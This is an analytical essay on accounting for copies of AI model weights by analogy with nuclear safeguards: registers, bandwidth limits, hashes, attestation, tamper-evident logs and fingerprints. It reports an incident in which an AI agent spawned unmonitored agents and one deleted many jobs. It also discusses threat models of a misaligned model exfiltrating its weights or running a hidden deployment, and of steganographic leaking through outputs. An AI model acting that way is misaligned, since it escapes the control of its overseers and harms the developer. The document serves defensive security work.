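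A reformatted file is still the same version if software could recover the original numbers exactly. A file that FlashBoot has only rearranged is therefore the same version, although every byte may be in a different position. If the software also rounds the weights to 4 bits, the lost digits cannot be recovered, and the result is a derived version.

Fine-tuning can produce a small add-on instead of a complete new model. The developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a limited number of extra parameters that modify their effect. For a one-trillion-parameter model, an add-on with 0.5% as many parameters takes up 10 GB at 16 bits. The add-on can't run by itself, so it isn't a copy of the model. But it could be valuable to a thief who already has the base weights, or to anyone if the developer has published them. It should have its own entry in the register, linked to the version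 it modifies. If an instance loads one base model and several add-ons, the register should show one loaded copy of the base and list the add-ons loaded with it.

Distillation means training a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. The second model has its own weights and is often much smaller, so it counts as a new model, not a copy. When a developer distils its own model, the register should record the new model and the one it learned from. An outsider who distils the model from its answers never touches the weights, so the register doesn't change. RAND includes this kind of mimicry in its study of weight theft because the outsider may gain much of the same capability. The developer would have to look at how customers use the service to detect it.

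### What a register should record

Each entry in the register should let someone who has never seen the copy find it, identify it and name the person responsible for it. The example entry below describes a disk cache in the imaginary developer's serving fleet.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy number | C-0871 |
| Version and parents | V-43, a 4-bit version of V-40 |
| Form | Complete; 0.5 TB; rearranged for 8 accelerators |
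| Hash | Value computed when the software wrote the file |
| Place | Local drives of server 212, region B |
| Operator of the machine | Name of the cloud company |
| Custodian | Head of serving for region B |
| Origin | Cloned from C-0412 on 3 November 2026 at 14:05 by deployment job 5519 |
| Purpose and approval | Customer service; approved with the release of V-43 |
| Encryption | Encrypted; key K-19 |
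| Planned end | When region B stops serving V-43 |
| Actual end | Blank until somebody deletes or transfers the copy |

A nuclear plant keeps similar records for a sealed can, listing its identity, contents, location and custodian. The most important addition for weights is the origin, because a copy of the weights, unlike a can of uranium oxide, can be the source of hundreds of others. If the developer discovers that an intruder had access to C-0412 in October, it can use the origin field to find every copy that may have come from a corrupted original. Similarly, if V-40 turns out to have a hidden flaw, the developer can use the record of parents to find the derived versions that may have inherited it.

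The operator and the custodian need separate fields because they often work for different organisations. Five companies ran the 504-accelerator cluster. Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom operated the cloud, Lablup supplied the job-management software, NVIDIA the accelerators and VAST Data the storage. Each could reasonably assume that another was tracking old checkpoints.

People could fill in the entries for 40 checkpoints by hand, but not for 1,200 copies in a serving fleet that restarts machines all day, so the software that makes each copy has to create its entry. A custodian can then answer for a whole pool of machines. Copies that exist only briefly should have entries too. The lower tiers of Part 74 exempt items that last less than about two weeks, but that exemption makes little sense for weights, because a server can clone 2 TB in a few seconds and a copy loaded for an hour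 gives a thief plenty of time.

After a file is deleted, it may still exist in a snapshot or backup, or on a failed drive awaiting collection. The developer should keep the copy's entry open until the last snapshot or backup has expired and someone has confirmed that the drive was erased or destroyed.

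## Can a register of copies be balanced like a nuclear account?

A developer with a register of copies can check it the way a fuel plant checks its ledger, by working out how many copies there should be, counting them and investigating any difference. This would reveal a lost drive, a forgotten backup, or a deletion that somebody recorded but never carried out. But it would miss a thief who copied the weights over a network, because the developer would still have every copy it had before. To detect that kind of theft, the developer has to keep accounts of something that copying uses up, and the most useful candidate is outbound data.

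### The copy equation

The equation for a nuclear plant translates easily:

closing copies = opening copies + created − destroyed − transferred

Sending a file normally leaves the original in place, so "transferred" here covers only copies that another organisation takes over, such as an encrypted drive handed to a government laboratory that keeps its own register. If the developer sends a file from one region to another, that counts as one copy created, and also as one destroyed only if somebody then deletes the original.

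Suppose the imaginary developer starts the week with its 1,354 copies. Its software then creates 109 and deletes 64, and the developer hands over one drive holding a copy. At the end of the week, the register should show 1,354 + 109 − 64 − 1 = 1,398 copies. The table compares that figure with the count in four situations. The last column leaves out the copy handed over.

| What happened during the week | Copies in the register | Copies found | Difference | Copies that exist |
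|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1,398 | 1,398 | 0 | 1,398 |
| Somebody took a drive holding one copy | 1,398 | 1,397 | 1 | 1,398 |
| An engineer left an unlisted copy on a company server | 1,398 | 1,399 | −1 | 1,399 |
| A thief copied the weights to an outside machine | 1,398 | 1,398 | 0 | 1,399 |

Copies of model weights are counted in whole numbers, so the count has no measurement error. A uranium plant may ignore a difference between its recorded and measured amounts if it is less than three standard errors, which can be several kilograms at a large plant. A developer should explain a difference of even one copy, just as a nuclear facility that holds only sealed items has to explain one missing can.

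Timing can still cause errors. In the reinforcement learning run that Yao and He described, six serving instances loaded almost 390 copies a day, so they would load about 16 during an hour-long count. A fuel plant avoids this problem by halting transfers during a count. A developer can leave its machines running if each one reports what it held at the same moment, such as midnight, and the register shows what should have been there then.

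The developer has to match individual entries as well as totals. If a drive disappears in the same week that an engineer leaves an unlisted copy on a server, the count is still 1,398 because the two problems cancel out. A negative difference deserves more attention than it usually gets at a fuel plant, where an apparent gain of uranium often comes from a poor measurement. For a developer, it means a copy exists that no custodian knew to protect.

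### Why the account balances after a theft

The last row of the table doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. A balance compares what the records show should be present with what is present.
2. It can therefore reveal a theft only if the theft changes what is present or what is in the records.
3. Copying weights to an outside machine changes nothing on the developer's machines.
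4. The thief does not enter the new copy in the register.

Balancing the register therefore cannot reveal the theft of a model. Stealing L kilograms of uranium lowers the ending inventory by L and raises the inventory difference by L. But making S outside copies of a model changes neither the count nor the register, so the difference is zero for any S.

The third premise fails if the thief takes the drive itself. An ordinary count will then find the loss, as it would for a stolen can of plutonium. This is a good reason to number drives and count them, particularly those awaiting repair or destruction.

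The fourth premise fails if the system makes an entry automatically whenever anyone reads the weights. The register would then show 1,399 copies against 1,398 found, and the developer would know to look for a missing copy. Automatic entries measure the "created" term, so the register no longer relies on whoever makes a copy to report it. Relying on those reports is a weakness similar to one in the uranium accounts of the Luch institute, which assumed its losses instead of measuring them.

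Some developers already have part of what balancing a register would require. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must present a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An auditor could check the register against the approval records, since the register's software did not create them. If a session was approved to make one evaluation copy, the register should have one matching entry. Access that bypassed the approval system would appear in neither record unless the storage system logged it separately.

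AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) contrasts copying with finite material as part of a wider argument. It argues that nuclear controls work because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and a few countries can withhold them, while AI has no comparable input and companies have commercial reasons to spread their models. This is a serious objection to an international regime modelled on the IAEA, but a weaker one to a developer's internal accounts. A company can withhold a model's weights as long as it sells access through its own service, which can reach millions of customers without giving any of them the weights.

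### Sampling for one extra copy

A fuel plant can check its cans by sampling because a thief usually needs several of them, so a partial check will probably find a gap. With weights, a single extra copy is a full loss. Putting r = 1 into the fuel plant's sampling formula gives

n = N × (1 − 0.01) = 0.99 × N

To be 99% sure of finding a single unlisted copy, the developer has to check 99% of the places where it could be. Those places are all the servers, storage systems, backups and workstations that could hold the file. The register's entries don't count, since an unlisted copy is by definition not at any of them. If there are 20,000 such places, the developer has to check 19,800.

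That is less of a burden than it would be for cans of uranium, because software can search thousands of machines at once. A developer might as well search all 20,000. The harder problem is that the copy may be on none of them. The chance of finding it is

P = p × c

where p is the chance that the copy is somewhere in the search area and c is the share of that area the developer checks. If a thief is 90% likely to have moved the copy elsewhere, a complete search has a 10% chance of finding it. Searching again doesn't help. Repeated rounds will probably reveal a gap in a vault sooner or later, but a copy on a stranger's computer will escape every round.

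It is still worth searching for stray copies because they are easier to steal than well-guarded ones. A developer can also limit the places where stray copies turn up. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists technical controls to stop anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. If those controls work, searches can focus on storage inside the perimeter.

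### Correct and complete declarations

International inspectors have faced much the same difficulty. They call a state's declaration correct if the material it lists is present in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Material accounting is good at testing correctness. In the last two rows of the copy table, the register is correct but incomplete.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's accounts for its declared nuclear material were in order while it secretly ran a large enrichment programme. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place, but some of the enrichment work was at Tuwaitha too, in buildings they did not visit. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls the IAEA extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception.

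In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. To check whether the declaration was complete, the IAEA analysed samples from the plant. It concluded that the plutonium came from several operations over several years, so there was probably more of it than North Korea had declared. The IAEA could tell that the declaration was wrong without finding the missing plutonium.

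The IAEA widened its methods after these cases. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places not on the list of nuclear sites and wipe surfaces there to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency also studies satellite images and trade data. With these methods, it looks for what a secret programme would need or leave behind.

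A developer can check its register in a similar way, by comparing it with server purchases, cloud bills and records of network connections. Someone should inspect in person any machine that appears in those records but not in the inventory of machines. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's plans, includes the goal of having comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027. The company intends to use AI systems to search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders.

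ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later report from the company, describes an incident that shows the need for this. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that no automated system was monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. No weights were stolen, but the incident shows that a developer can fail to notice activity on a cluster it runs.

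The comparison with the IAEA fails for copies outside the developer's systems. A secret enrichment programme needs buildings, equipment and uranium, and inspectors with enough access can look for all three. A stolen file may be on any large enough drive in the world, and the developer has no right to inspect that drive. The developer can hope to make the register complete for its own machines and those of its contractors, but it can only try to detect other copies as they leave those machines.

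### Storage and accelerators

Although the number of possible copies is unlimited, each copy takes up space in some machine. A developer can balance the space:

used storage = registered copies + other identified files + unidentified data

The storage system records exactly how many bytes it holds. The uncertainty comes from identifying what those bytes are, and it affects the balance as an inaccurate scale affects a uranium account. By the IAEA's usual standard, the standard deviation can be at most the loss to be detected divided by 3.3. To detect an unlisted 2 TB copy, the standard deviation of the amount of unidentified data would therefore have to be no more than about 0.6 TB. For a 0.5 TB, 4-bit version, the limit is about 0.15 TB.

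This would be difficult on a busy training cluster. The 504-accelerator cluster added more than 9 TB of data a day, so 2 TB was only about five hours' growth. The balance becomes useful if the software that writes each large file also labels it, because most of the growth is then identified and a new unlabeled file of several hundred gigabytes is easy to see.

Accelerators are easier to account for because they are physical objects with serial numbers. Each one is serving a model, training, running an evaluation, idle or under repair, and cannot fully do two of these at once. If each of the imaginary developer's 600 instances uses 16 accelerators with 200 GB of memory apiece, an instance has 3.2 TB of memory. The weights fill 2 TB and the rest holds working data for the conversations in progress, so a second full copy would not fit. Anyone who wanted to run an unlisted copy would need at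 least ten more accelerators, which would have to come from the developer's total. Power readings are an independent check, because a machine listed as idle should not draw as much power as one running a large model.

Accounting for accelerators would help detect unauthorised use of a model on the developer's own hardware. Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, one of which was the model setting up a persistent hidden deployment of this kind. It rated its monitoring as only a weak safeguard against this. Accelerator accounts would not reveal a thief who ran the model on rented machines in another country, because none of the developer's accelerators would be missing.

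### Accounting for outbound data

A thief who copies the weights over a network does not reduce the developer's stock of copies, but the bytes still have to cross the edge of its systems. The time this takes is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Moving it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server's network connection, and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

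| Speed | 4-bit version (0.5 TB) | 16-bit weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 27 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1 hour | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 1.9 days | 13 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 18.5 days | 130 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 46 days | 185 days | 3.5 years |

Outbound traffic accounting means measuring this flow and explaining it. The developer adds up what should have left and subtracts it from what did leave. Suppose one of the imaginary developer's four regions has the following figures for a day:

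| Outbound data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Measured at the edge of the region | 5.35 TB |
| Answers to customers, from billing records | −1.00 TB |
| Addressing, encryption and formatting added to those answers | −0.30 TB |
| Two registered copies of V-40 sent to another region | −4.00 TB |
| Logs and monitoring data | −0.03 TB |
| Unexplained | 0.02 TB |

The fourth row connects the traffic to the register. When the developer sends weights to another region, the register gains an entry and the network carries a matching number of bytes. If 2 TB leaves and no entry appears, the developer has found a discrepancy that the copy equation couldn't show. The developer can check the answers sent to customers against billing records, which a different part of the company keeps for other purposes.

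The remaining 20 GB is 1% of the model's size. Whether it needs an investigation depends on how much the unexplained amount varies on ordinary days. Traffic accounting therefore involves measurement error, which counting copies avoided, so it needs thresholds, false alarm rates and trend tests.

### Why limits belong close to each machine

The total outbound data for a whole fleet is too coarse a measure to be of much use. If the imaginary developer's service produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes of text per token, it sends out 4 TB of text a day, twice the size of the model. A limit on the fleet's total would have to allow at least that much, so it could not stop a 2 TB copy of the model from leaving within a day.

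The picture changes as the measurement moves closer to the machine that holds the weights:

| Where the developer measures | Ordinary text per day | Days of ordinary text equal to one 2 TB copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, 600 instances | 4 TB | half a day |
| One region, 150 instances | 1 TB | 2 days |
| One instance | 6.7 GB | 300 days |

An instance that sent out 2 TB in a day would send 300 times its usual amount. Nuclear plants gain from the same effect when they test each production step separately. The figures for one instance apply only if the intruder controls just that instance, so the developer still needs totals for groups of machines.

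A developer has to apply its limits where a server or cluster connects to the ordinary network, because weights move constantly between machines inside a cluster. Yao and He sent about 260 GB of new weights to their serving instances every 22 minutes, which is at least 1.6 gigabits per second of legitimate traffic. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that the fast networks linking accelerators have no points where anyone could inspect traffic or enforce a rule.

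The right limit depends on how quickly the developer can notice and stop a suspicious transfer. If this takes a week, a limit of 6.6 megabits per second would prevent anyone from copying out even the full 0.5 TB version in that time. A tenfold safety margin would lower the limit to 0.66 megabits per second. An average instance in this example already sends 0.62 megabits per second of text, so this limit would leave almost no capacity for busy hours. The developer would have to accept a smaller margin, respond faster or send less data.

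### Bandwidth limits in practice

Anthropic has published more about such limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, than most developers. It introduced them in May 2025, among more than 100 new security measures, and described them as preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting intruders.

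By February 2026, Anthropic also counted the controls among its protections against its own models, since a model that tried to copy its weights out would use an unusual amount of bandwidth, and employees watching for high-bandwidth jobs might catch it. According to the same report, customers could reach Anthropic's main models through three outside cloud services as well as directly from the company, so a complete account of outgoing traffic would need figures from all four.

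Anthropic has not published its bandwidth limits. Keeping them secret makes sense, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether a thief would need hours or months to copy the weights. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still listed bandwidth limits among ten main controls for protecting weights, but the public version removed caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. Anthropic does not claim that the controls would stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

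The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to defend against those attackers, including state operations that may spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. It treats bandwidth accounting as a supplement and relies mainly on hardware that physically limits the flow of data out of the "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights. This limit would work even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question.

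To make the 0.5 TB version take three years to leave, the developer would have to limit the enclave's output to about 42 kilobits per second, or roughly 1,300 tokens of text per second. A single average instance in the imaginary public service produces about 19,000 tokens per second, almost fifteen times that limit.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges this constraint. Its cap assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and the standard requires other controls where they are not. This assumption suits the developers the standard was mainly written for, which use their best models internally to automate AI research. They can keep systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and send out only results, without the long reasoning that models produce before an answer. A company serving the same model to the public could do this far less.

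Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect to each other directly, so large transfers between them have to go by encrypted drive. This is inconvenient and might rule out training one model across several sites, but it makes transfers easier to account for. A drive is a physical item with a number, a custodian and a seal, so its loss can be noticed. The sending site can report its departure and the receiving site its arrival, as two fuel plants do with a drum of uranium.

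Anthropic's view of isolated networks has shifted during 2026. In May, it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much extreme security practices would slow its work. It had looked into the systems that would take longest to change before it could operate air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, and it planned to move serving systems into isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs really come from a particular set of weights. Such a check could strengthen traffic accounts, which otherwise show how much data left labeled as customers' answers but not whether the data really was answers.

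Bandwidth limits protect weights because weights are large, so they do little for smaller secrets. RAND notes that insights about how to build better algorithms can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Distillation also needs little data. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic puts the volume for a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts. At 20,000 tokens each, they would total about 800 MB, or 0.04% of the 2 TB model.

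## What can hashes, signatures and logs prove about copies?

A register of copies is only as reliable as the records behind it. Someone who swaps one file for another, or deletes the log entry for a download, can make false accounts balance, just as a clerk at a nuclear fuel plant could by inventing a shipment. Developers can make such changes detectable with hashes, signatures, hardware attestation and chained logs, and they can watermark the weights so that a leaked copy can be recognised.

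### Hashing two terabytes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. As Gan and Ghodsi explain in *Sentry* (2025), a secure function makes it very hard to find two files with the same hash, or to find a file that produces a given hash. If the hash of the disk cache on server 212 matches the one in its register entry, the developer can treat the cache and the original as identical.

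Many hash functions process a file block by block and need the result from one block before they can start the next. This is slow for very large files, so software can use a hash tree instead. It splits the file into shards and hashes each one separately, which lets many processors share the work. Then it joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With shards of 1 GB, a 2 TB file has 2,000 shards and the software reaches the root in 11 rounds. To check one shard against the root, a computer needs only that shard and 11 other hashes, which total 352 bytes.

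In practice, disk speed limits how fast model weights can be hashed. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, timed open-source signing software on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose files total 2.2 TB. Hashing took about 1,940 seconds, or 32 minutes, with almost any shard size. At that rate, 2 TB takes 29 minutes and a full 14 TB checkpoint takes 3.4 hours. Larger shards did shrink the list of hashes, from about 700 MB with 1 MB shards to 0.5 MB with 2 GB shards. Two days later, Schrock (2025), in *change default shard size to 1GB*, raised the software's default shard size to 1 GB.

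Servers can hash their own disks at the same time, so the imaginary developer could check its 754 copies on disk within a few hours. Its other 600 copies are in accelerator memory. Gan and Ghodsi built software that hashes weights on the accelerator as they load, up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. They recommend checking weights before every use, because an insider can alter a file that passed an earlier check. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at the Chinese technology company ByteDance.

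### What a hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that two files are identical. It doesn't show how many other copies exist, because every copy has the same hash.

Two files can also have different hashes and still contain the same model. If FlashBoot rearranges the weights for a new set of machines, the new hash will have no visible relation to the old one. Rounding the weights to 4 bits or encrypting the file has the same effect. Even one extra byte at the start of a file moves every shard boundary, so none of the 2,000 shards will match. A search by hash will find copies that engineers left behind, but anyone who wants to hide a copy can easily defeat the search.

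If software has only rearranged a file, the developer can restore the original order and hash the result. A 4-bit version can't be restored this way, so the conversion software has to record the new file's hash and its parent during the conversion. Gan and Ghodsi's software can also hash individual layers. If fine-tuning changed only a few layers, the hashes of the others still match and identify the original model.

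The developer also has to trust the machine that does the hashing. An intruder who controls a server can make it return the expected 32-byte hash without reading any file.

### Signing a model

A hash can't reveal tampering if an attacker can change both the file and the hash the developer compares it with. Signatures address this problem. The developer computes a signature from the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

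Most models consist of many files. The current signing standard, which the Open Source Security Foundation (an industry group) published in June 2025, covers them all with one signature. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), the software lists every file with its hash, signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file. To verify a model, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security.

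CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its release. It also recommends signing again after every fine-tuning, distillation or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). If each new signature refers to the previous one, the signatures record which model each version came from, and the developer can compare this record with the parent models listed in its register.

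A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this list of files and that the files haven't changed since. The signer may still have lied about where the model came from. Someone who steals the key can sign anything, so some systems use signing certificates that expire quickly. Sigstore, a signing system that the standard supports, also records signatures in a log that others can inspect, so the owner of an identity can look for signatures it didn't make. A developer with secret models can run a private version of Sigstore.

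Signatures don't reveal extra copies. A stolen copy passes verification just as the original does, and a thief who wants it to be anonymous can delete the signature file.

### Proving which weights a machine loaded

Hardware attestation gives the developer evidence about a server that does not depend on the server's own software being honest. The process has four steps:

1. When a protected environment starts on the server, the hardware hashes the software it loads.
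2. Someone who wants to check the server sends it a random number, so that it cannot reuse an old reply.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the number with a secret key that only it can use.
4. The checker verifies the signature through the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the expected one.

A large model needs accelerators as well as a main processor, so the checker wants evidence from both kinds of chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines a report from each. The system encrypts the links between the chips, and the server's operating system cannot read the weights. Cohere, an AI developer that sells a service of this kind, uses the two reports to establish that the hardware is genuine, has its security settings on and is running the expected code. Anthropic has published design principles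 for such services, which can protect customers' data, the weights or both.

None of this necessarily identifies the weights. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's accelerator report covers the chip's firmware and driver. A server normally reads its weights from disk after the hardware has measured the startup software.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in protected hardware, closes this gap with a hash tree. It puts the root hash of the weights into the server's startup settings, which the hardware measures. Whenever the server reads a 4-kilobyte block of weights, its operating system's kernel hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match the root hash, the read fails. The attestation therefore shows that the server could not have loaded different weights from that disk.

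In Tinfoil's tests, the tree added 0.8% to the size of the files. Loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer, but the model then ran at full speed. Preparing the 554 GB files of Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. At the same rates, a 2 TB model would take about 48 minutes to prepare and need 16 GB for its tree. The imaginary developer could then request attestations from all 600 serving instances and compare the root hashes with its register, without relying on reports from staff in each region.

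Attestation can also link a 4-bit version to its original. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which protected hardware converts the model and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. The prototype had no accelerators and ran an 8-billion-parameter model at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary accelerator. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an Intel processor with an NVIDIA accelerator and adds less than 11% to the time for common operations, so speed is no longer a strong objection. This system can attest to fine-tuning as well as quantization.

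Physical access is a more serious weakness. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek reports that the attack, called TEE.fail, can also compromise the keys behind NVIDIA's attestation. An attacker with these keys could run a model without any protection while the checker received valid reports. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that NVIDIA did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering. Attestation is thus good evidence when the attacker is remote, but weaker evidence when the attacker works in the data centre or is a government that controls it.

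Attestation also covers only the machine that answers. The disk that supplied the weights may have supplied them to another machine as well.

### Checking a model's answers

A developer can also test which weights a machine is using by checking its outputs. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* to catch intruders who hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers.

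A model usually chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same weights and seed should therefore choose almost the same tokens, with small differences because chips round numbers differently. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and too many unlikely changes will reveal the intruder.

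Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they estimated that less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry hidden data without detection. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through its answers would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Such a test would check the entry for answers to customers in the imaginary developer's traffic accounts.

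Cryptographic proofs can show that an answer came from particular weights without anyone repeating the calculation, but they are still slow. One existing method took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The lighter method in that paper takes milliseconds, but its security depends partly on the assumption that different models' internal calculations can be told apart.

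### Chained logs

A log can show that a particular account read a file at a particular time. In a chained log, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

entry hash = H(event + previous entry hash)

where H is the hash function. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a working example in which the first entry uses a fixed starting value. Part of the imaginary developer's log might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

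| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Entry hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-0412 created on server 118 | start | 7a1… |
| 2 | Job 5519 read C-0412 | 7a1… | c93… |
| 3 | C-0871 created on server 212 | c93… | 04e… |

If someone deletes the second entry, the third still refers to c93…, which no longer matches any entry. If someone edits the second entry, its hash changes and no longer matches c93… either. A program that recalculates the chain from the start will find the first mismatch.

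If someone deletes the last entry in a hash-chained log, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. An administrator with full control can also change an old entry and recalculate every hash after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genome design, acknowledges that the system's own log has both problems. If a second party keeps the latest hash and the number of entries, it can detect any later deletion or rewriting of those entries.

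Public logs of website certificates already use this principle, but with a hash tree instead of a simple chain. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an internet standards document, explains how to use the tree to prove efficiently that the current log still contains everything in an earlier version. An auditor needs about 20 hashes to confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking records by their hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on digital timestamps.

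All these methods protect existing entries, but they do not reveal events that nobody recorded. *AuditWeave* (2026) states that its sealed log assumes honest recording.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the effects of dishonest recording by harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and log their actions. They made one harness omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Even without sabotage, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because it did not record replies it had rejected.

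Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness, at the points where the harness had to contact the model or act on its surroundings, and checked each record against the other. In one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. In a similar test, the best AI reader, working from the harness's record alone, noticed only about half of the alterations. These experiments concerned agents' actions, but they suggest fairly directly that adding a second log of weight copies would help more than putting a stronger seal on a single log.

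For weights, the second log has to be somewhere a copy must pass through. The storage system is an obvious place, but serving instances that clone weights from each other bypass it, so the serving machines also need independent logs. Backups and snapshots need them too.

### Who must be unable to write or silence the log

An administrator of a storage server can often read the weights, switch off logging and edit old entries, so one person can steal a copy and remove the evidence. Nuclear plants try to avoid giving one person both powers by separating accounting from production. General computer security follows the same principle. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls in the US government's standard catalogue, one on separating duties and one on protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion.

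At the imaginary developer, nobody who can read the weights should be able to edit, delete or stop the log. The rule has to cover the administrators of the storage and serving machines, senior managers and any AI agents with administrator rights. The machines can send each entry immediately to a system run by a separate team with no access to the weights. An outside auditor can keep the latest hash, because the logging team could otherwise rewrite its own records.

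A thief may find it easier to stop a log from recording than to falsify it. To make gaps visible, the developer can have every machine send an entry once a minute, even if nothing has happened. It can also set the storage system to release weights only after the log has confirmed the entry, but then new serving instances can't start if the log fails. Without this rule, a busy system may lose entries by accident, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* treats whether a log stays complete under real load as a separate question.

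US nuclear rules require a plant to be able to detect falsification by any single employee and by certain pairs. A developer could adopt the same test. The most dangerous pair would be a storage administrator and a member of the logging team, who could together let a copy out and keep it from being recorded. The auditor's hash would stop them from changing old entries, but it would not reveal an event that was never logged. The developer would need another record that neither of them controls, such as traffic measurements from the network team, to detect such an event.

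A claim supported by logs must also be precise. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that anyone making a claim should first name the policy, the period, the records that would settle the claim and who writes those records. For example, the developer might claim that a second person approved every read of V-40 in November 2026. The evidence would be the storage log and the approval log, each written by a different team.

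If the approval log is complete, a single read without an approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the developer has to show that the storage log captured every read and match each read to an approval. If the approval log for one hour is missing and no surviving record covers that hour's reads, the claim is undecidable under Zhao's rules unless another read contradicts it. Even complete logs show only which account read the weights, and someone other than the account's owner may have been using it.

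### Recognising a leaked model

When a suspicious model appears on the internet, a hash will identify it only if nobody has changed it. A model fingerprint is a feature that survives some changes. It may be a natural property of the weights or something the developer adds.

*SELF* (2025) calculates a fingerprint directly from a model's weights, so the investigator needs the suspect model's weight files. In its tests on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning that badly damaged the model's performance still left the fingerprint close to the original. Attempts to make the fingerprint resemble that of an unrelated model also had limited success.

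If the suspect model is available only through a service, the investigator has to work from its answers. Many older methods train a model to give a particular answer to a secret question. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, lower precision, merging with another model or even a different system prompt can weaken these responses. The paper's method spreads an identity code over the answers to ordinary questions and uses error correction to recover the code when some bits are wrong.

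*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) puts a fingerprint in the way a model writes about a chosen subject. The researchers tested three fingerprinted models under 19 conditions, including later modifications and deliberate attacks, and detected the fingerprint in all 57 cases. It also survived fine-tuning on each of four datasets in a model with 3 billion parameters. None of the three models without a fingerprint produced a false match, but a method that wrongly matched one unrelated model in three would still pass that test about 30% of the time.

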